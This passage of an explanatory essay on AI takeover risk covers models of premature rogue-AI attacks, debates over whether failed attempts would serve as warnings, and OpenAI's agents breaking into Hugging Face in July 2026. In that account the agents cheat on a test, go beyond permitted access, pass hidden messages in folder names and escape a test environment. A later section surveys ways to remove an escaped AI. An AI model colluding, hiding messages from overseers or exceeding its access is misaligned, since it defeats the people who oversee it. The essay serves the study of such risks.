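In another version, AIs appear one after another over five years. The preparation time they need falls from ten years for the first to one year for the last, and later AIs make more accurate guesses. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The AIs won only when titotal spread their arrival over 50 years and assumed the first ones needed a century to prepare. A much faster successor then overtook the early AIs while they were still preparing. When the first ones needed 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again.

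All these versions assume that the AIs make independent errors, which is doubtful if many of them are copies of one model. If the errors of 1,000 AIs have a correlation of 0.9, the average time to the first attack rises from about 3.5 years to about 8. In about one case in seven, no AI attacks for at least ten years.

An early attack might also succeed. An AI that needs ten years to reach an 80% chance of winning could have a fair chance after eight. Correlated errors would therefore make the first attack later and more dangerous.

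The model also assumes that AIs are bad at judging their chances of taking over. If they became good at judging their chances before they became good at taking over, few would attack too soon. Similarly, a captain may get no warning of a mutiny, because sailors who plot well keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them.

titotal considers several other objections:

- **A sudden jump in ability:** an AI might go from harmless to unstoppable too quickly for a weaker one to attack first. titotal thinks this extremely unlikely, and adds that enough early attacks might lead people to halt AI development before the jump.
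- **Cooperation:** the AIs might agree to wait, or band together to stop the reckless ones. titotal replies that a few irrational members would undermine everyone's trust, and that people might detect the alliance.
- **Caution:** an AI might wait until it was almost certain of winning. titotal sees no reason to expect this of every AI, especially since a weak one may expect people to replace it soon.
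- **Complacency:** a laughably bad first attack might persuade people that there was no threat. titotal thinks this would matter only if there were few rogue AIs, because a series of stronger attacks would be hard to ignore.

How cautious a misaligned AI would be depends on how companies train their models. If companies trained every model to avoid gambles, as Thornley and MacAskill propose, there would be fewer hopeless early attacks to serve as warnings. That would probably still be better overall, because it would also prevent some attacks that might have succeeded.

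titotal also points out that one failed attack might set off others, as the remaining AIs rushed to act before people tightened security. The second attempt could then come within hours of the first and from many systems at once, before anyone had time to improve the defences. But most of those AIs would also be attacking before they were ready.

### Warnings that people might misread

Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be warning shots but doubt they would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A failed attempt would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a devastating biological weapon, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend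 against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to warnings. Models have already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, but only some of the time and in artificial situations. The two think it won't be news when later models try a little harder. In August 2025, they described the world's response so far as "a collective shrug".

Even people who took a warning seriously might not know what to fix. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause of the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven missions that later set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies can't investigate a model's behaviour in this way, and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. In August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of psychosis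 and suicide, chatbots were still flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

COVID-19 has been cited as an example of a wasted warning. Nobody could rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, yet the world did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. However, scientists still dispute where COVID came from, whereas a company whose AI tried to seize power would probably have records of what the AI did, so the company's responsibility might be harder to deny.

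Both sides cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. titotal uses them to argue that people react strongly to frightening new threats, since about 3,000 deaths led to passengers taking off their shoes at airports for 20 years. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They suggest that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were ready to propose one.

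These readings are compatible. A shock can make a government act, but what the government does depends on the plans people have already made. By 2026 this had become an argument for preparing for ambiguous warnings in particular. Companies replace their models often, and the models are much better at some things than others, so a clumsy or partial attempt seems more likely than many early writers on AI risk assumed. A company could decide now what it would do if it caught a model copying its own weights, including whom it would tell and what evidence it would need before it resumed training. That would make it harder for the company to explain the incident away when a release was at stake.

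Preparing has its own risks. People who expect a clear warning may put off precautions until it comes, and campaigners who call every minor fault a warning may be ignored when a serious one occurs.

### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a service for installing software. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

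On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team blocked one of the methods the agents had used to gain extra access, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The company then restarted its evaluations. The leaders handling the problem had not understood that agents were working together.

By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and were passing messages in folder names. They broke into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI had fixed particular faults and deleted the agents' shared notes, but the model still had the habits it had learned in training, so its agents got a second chance even without the earlier notes.

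A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to uncover the activity, and it responded much more forcefully than before. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public statement that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind most of the break-in. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

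OpenAI also now requires automated systems to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After a very serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring would catch a new kind of incident, because the company had improved its monitors using lessons from this one.

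The investigation was more like NASA's than Yudkowsky and Soares's account would suggest. It found, for example, that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the break-in came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The company is now training models to stop safely when a task seems impossible. But the investigators did not trace the behaviour to a particular mechanism inside the model, only to the circumstances that encouraged it.

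They also relied heavily on reasoning that people could read. At the Senate hearing Liu covered, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that people could not fully understand. If that became common, companies would learn less from each failure.

Politicians reacted quickly but did not agree on what to do. A new bill, reported on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

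At the hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 took part in the break-in. Hobbhahn called recent incidents "our warning shots". Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted AI companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Two other senators, one from each party, worried that a slowdown would help China. A third doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

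In June, before the break-in, the White House asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In August, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It still had not published the framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that people did not know which models it covered.

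This was a meaningful response, especially at OpenAI, but part of it resembles the one Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender", and OpenAI argued that security teams needed models with advanced hacking skills. They may be right, since Hugging Face had used AI models to help investigate the break-in. But using more AI does not address why the agents misbehaved.

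The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted to take over. A failed takeover would presumably frighten people more, so the incident is better evidence about smaller warnings, which companies can easily treat as technical faults until one harms somebody else. OpenAI had at least one other such warning that month. The day before it admitted its role in the break-in, it said it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped from its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

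### What happens after a failed coup

Coups provide a longer record of what follows a failed bid for power. After a coup fails, the ruler knows who some of his enemies are and has an excuse to remove many more people. Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees after soldiers tried to overthrow it in July 2016.

Political scientists who studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 found that rulers often greatly increased their personal power soon after a failed coup. Failed assassination attempts by outsiders did not have this effect, probably because they reveal less about which insiders are disloyal. Rulers who purge their opponents after a failed coup also tend to stay in office longer than those who don't.

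But a coup can make another one more likely. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that a coup within the past five years is associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. It suggests that an earlier coup shows later plotters that one is feasible and helps them coordinate. *The Coup Trap* describes the same pattern and says that countries stay at risk unless underlying conditions, such as their level of economic development, change. Both cover successful coups as well as failed ones, so they are weaker evidence about what follows a failure. Some of the added risk would also exist without the earlier coup, because the conditions that led to it are still there.

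Human plotters sometimes get a second chance. Ghana's government arrested the air force officer Jerry Rawlings after a failed mutiny in May 1979. Less than three weeks later, other soldiers freed him and he took power. Hitler took power just over nine years after his failed putsch of 1923. Both men survived their arrest and still had supporters who were free to act.

A developer that controls every copy of an AI can carry out a more thorough purge than Ghana's government, which could not arrest every soldier who sympathised with Rawlings. But training the next model in the same way may produce the same faults, just as a country that keeps a powerful and discontented army may face another coup.

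Later AIs could also learn from the failure. Public reports on the Hugging Face break-in describe what the agents did and how OpenAI caught them, and future models may be trained on those reports. OpenAI could keep the reports out of its own models' training, but it can't make other companies do the same. Keeping such reports secret would also keep defenders from learning from them.

Judging by how rulers have behaved after failed coups, a government might respond to a failed AI takeover by bringing all advanced AI under the control of a few officials. That would leave fewer systems to guard, but could make it easier for those officials, or a misaligned AI working for them, to seize power later.

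### Could people remove an AI that had escaped?

Withdrawing a model does not delete copies that have escaped. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to produce strong pulses over an area as large as the 48 contiguous US states. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, so many data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other countries with nuclear weapons might also think they were under attack and respond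 with their own.

A second option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. One way would be to disable the root servers of the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory that would work for about a day, and the AI could store the addresses it needed.

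Cutting physical connections would be more robust but much harder. More than 1,000 exchange points link the internet's networks, and companies have built or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. This would slow the AI down but wouldn't delete any copies of it, and people would have to hunt for those copies without the internet.

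The last option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some could spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while others could find and delete it. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and they might get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. But the paper deliberately considers the hardest case and leaves out local measures, such as cutting off a data centre's electricity. Those measures could work well against an AI that needed many advanced chips, because relatively few sites have that many and the site owners could check what was running. They would help less against a small model that could run on thousands of ordinary companies' machines.

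People would first have to work out what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape the international response. The agents could keep spreading while officials argued about whether a foreign government was responsible.

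A misaligned AI might recover if people delete only some of its copies. Suppose 10,000 copies are running and people delete 99% of them. If the remaining 100 double every week, there will be 10,000 again in less than seven weeks. The deletion would still help if people used those weeks to fix the security weakness that let the AI spread, since the survivors might then be unable to multiply.

Ordinary malware shows how slow such repairs can be. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, after Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness it exploited, yet seven years later the worm was still on hundreds of thousands of computers. Conficker could run on almost any office machine, so it could hide on more computers than a capable AI would be able to. But unlike OpenAI's agents in July, the worm could not look for a new weakness after people had fixed the old one.
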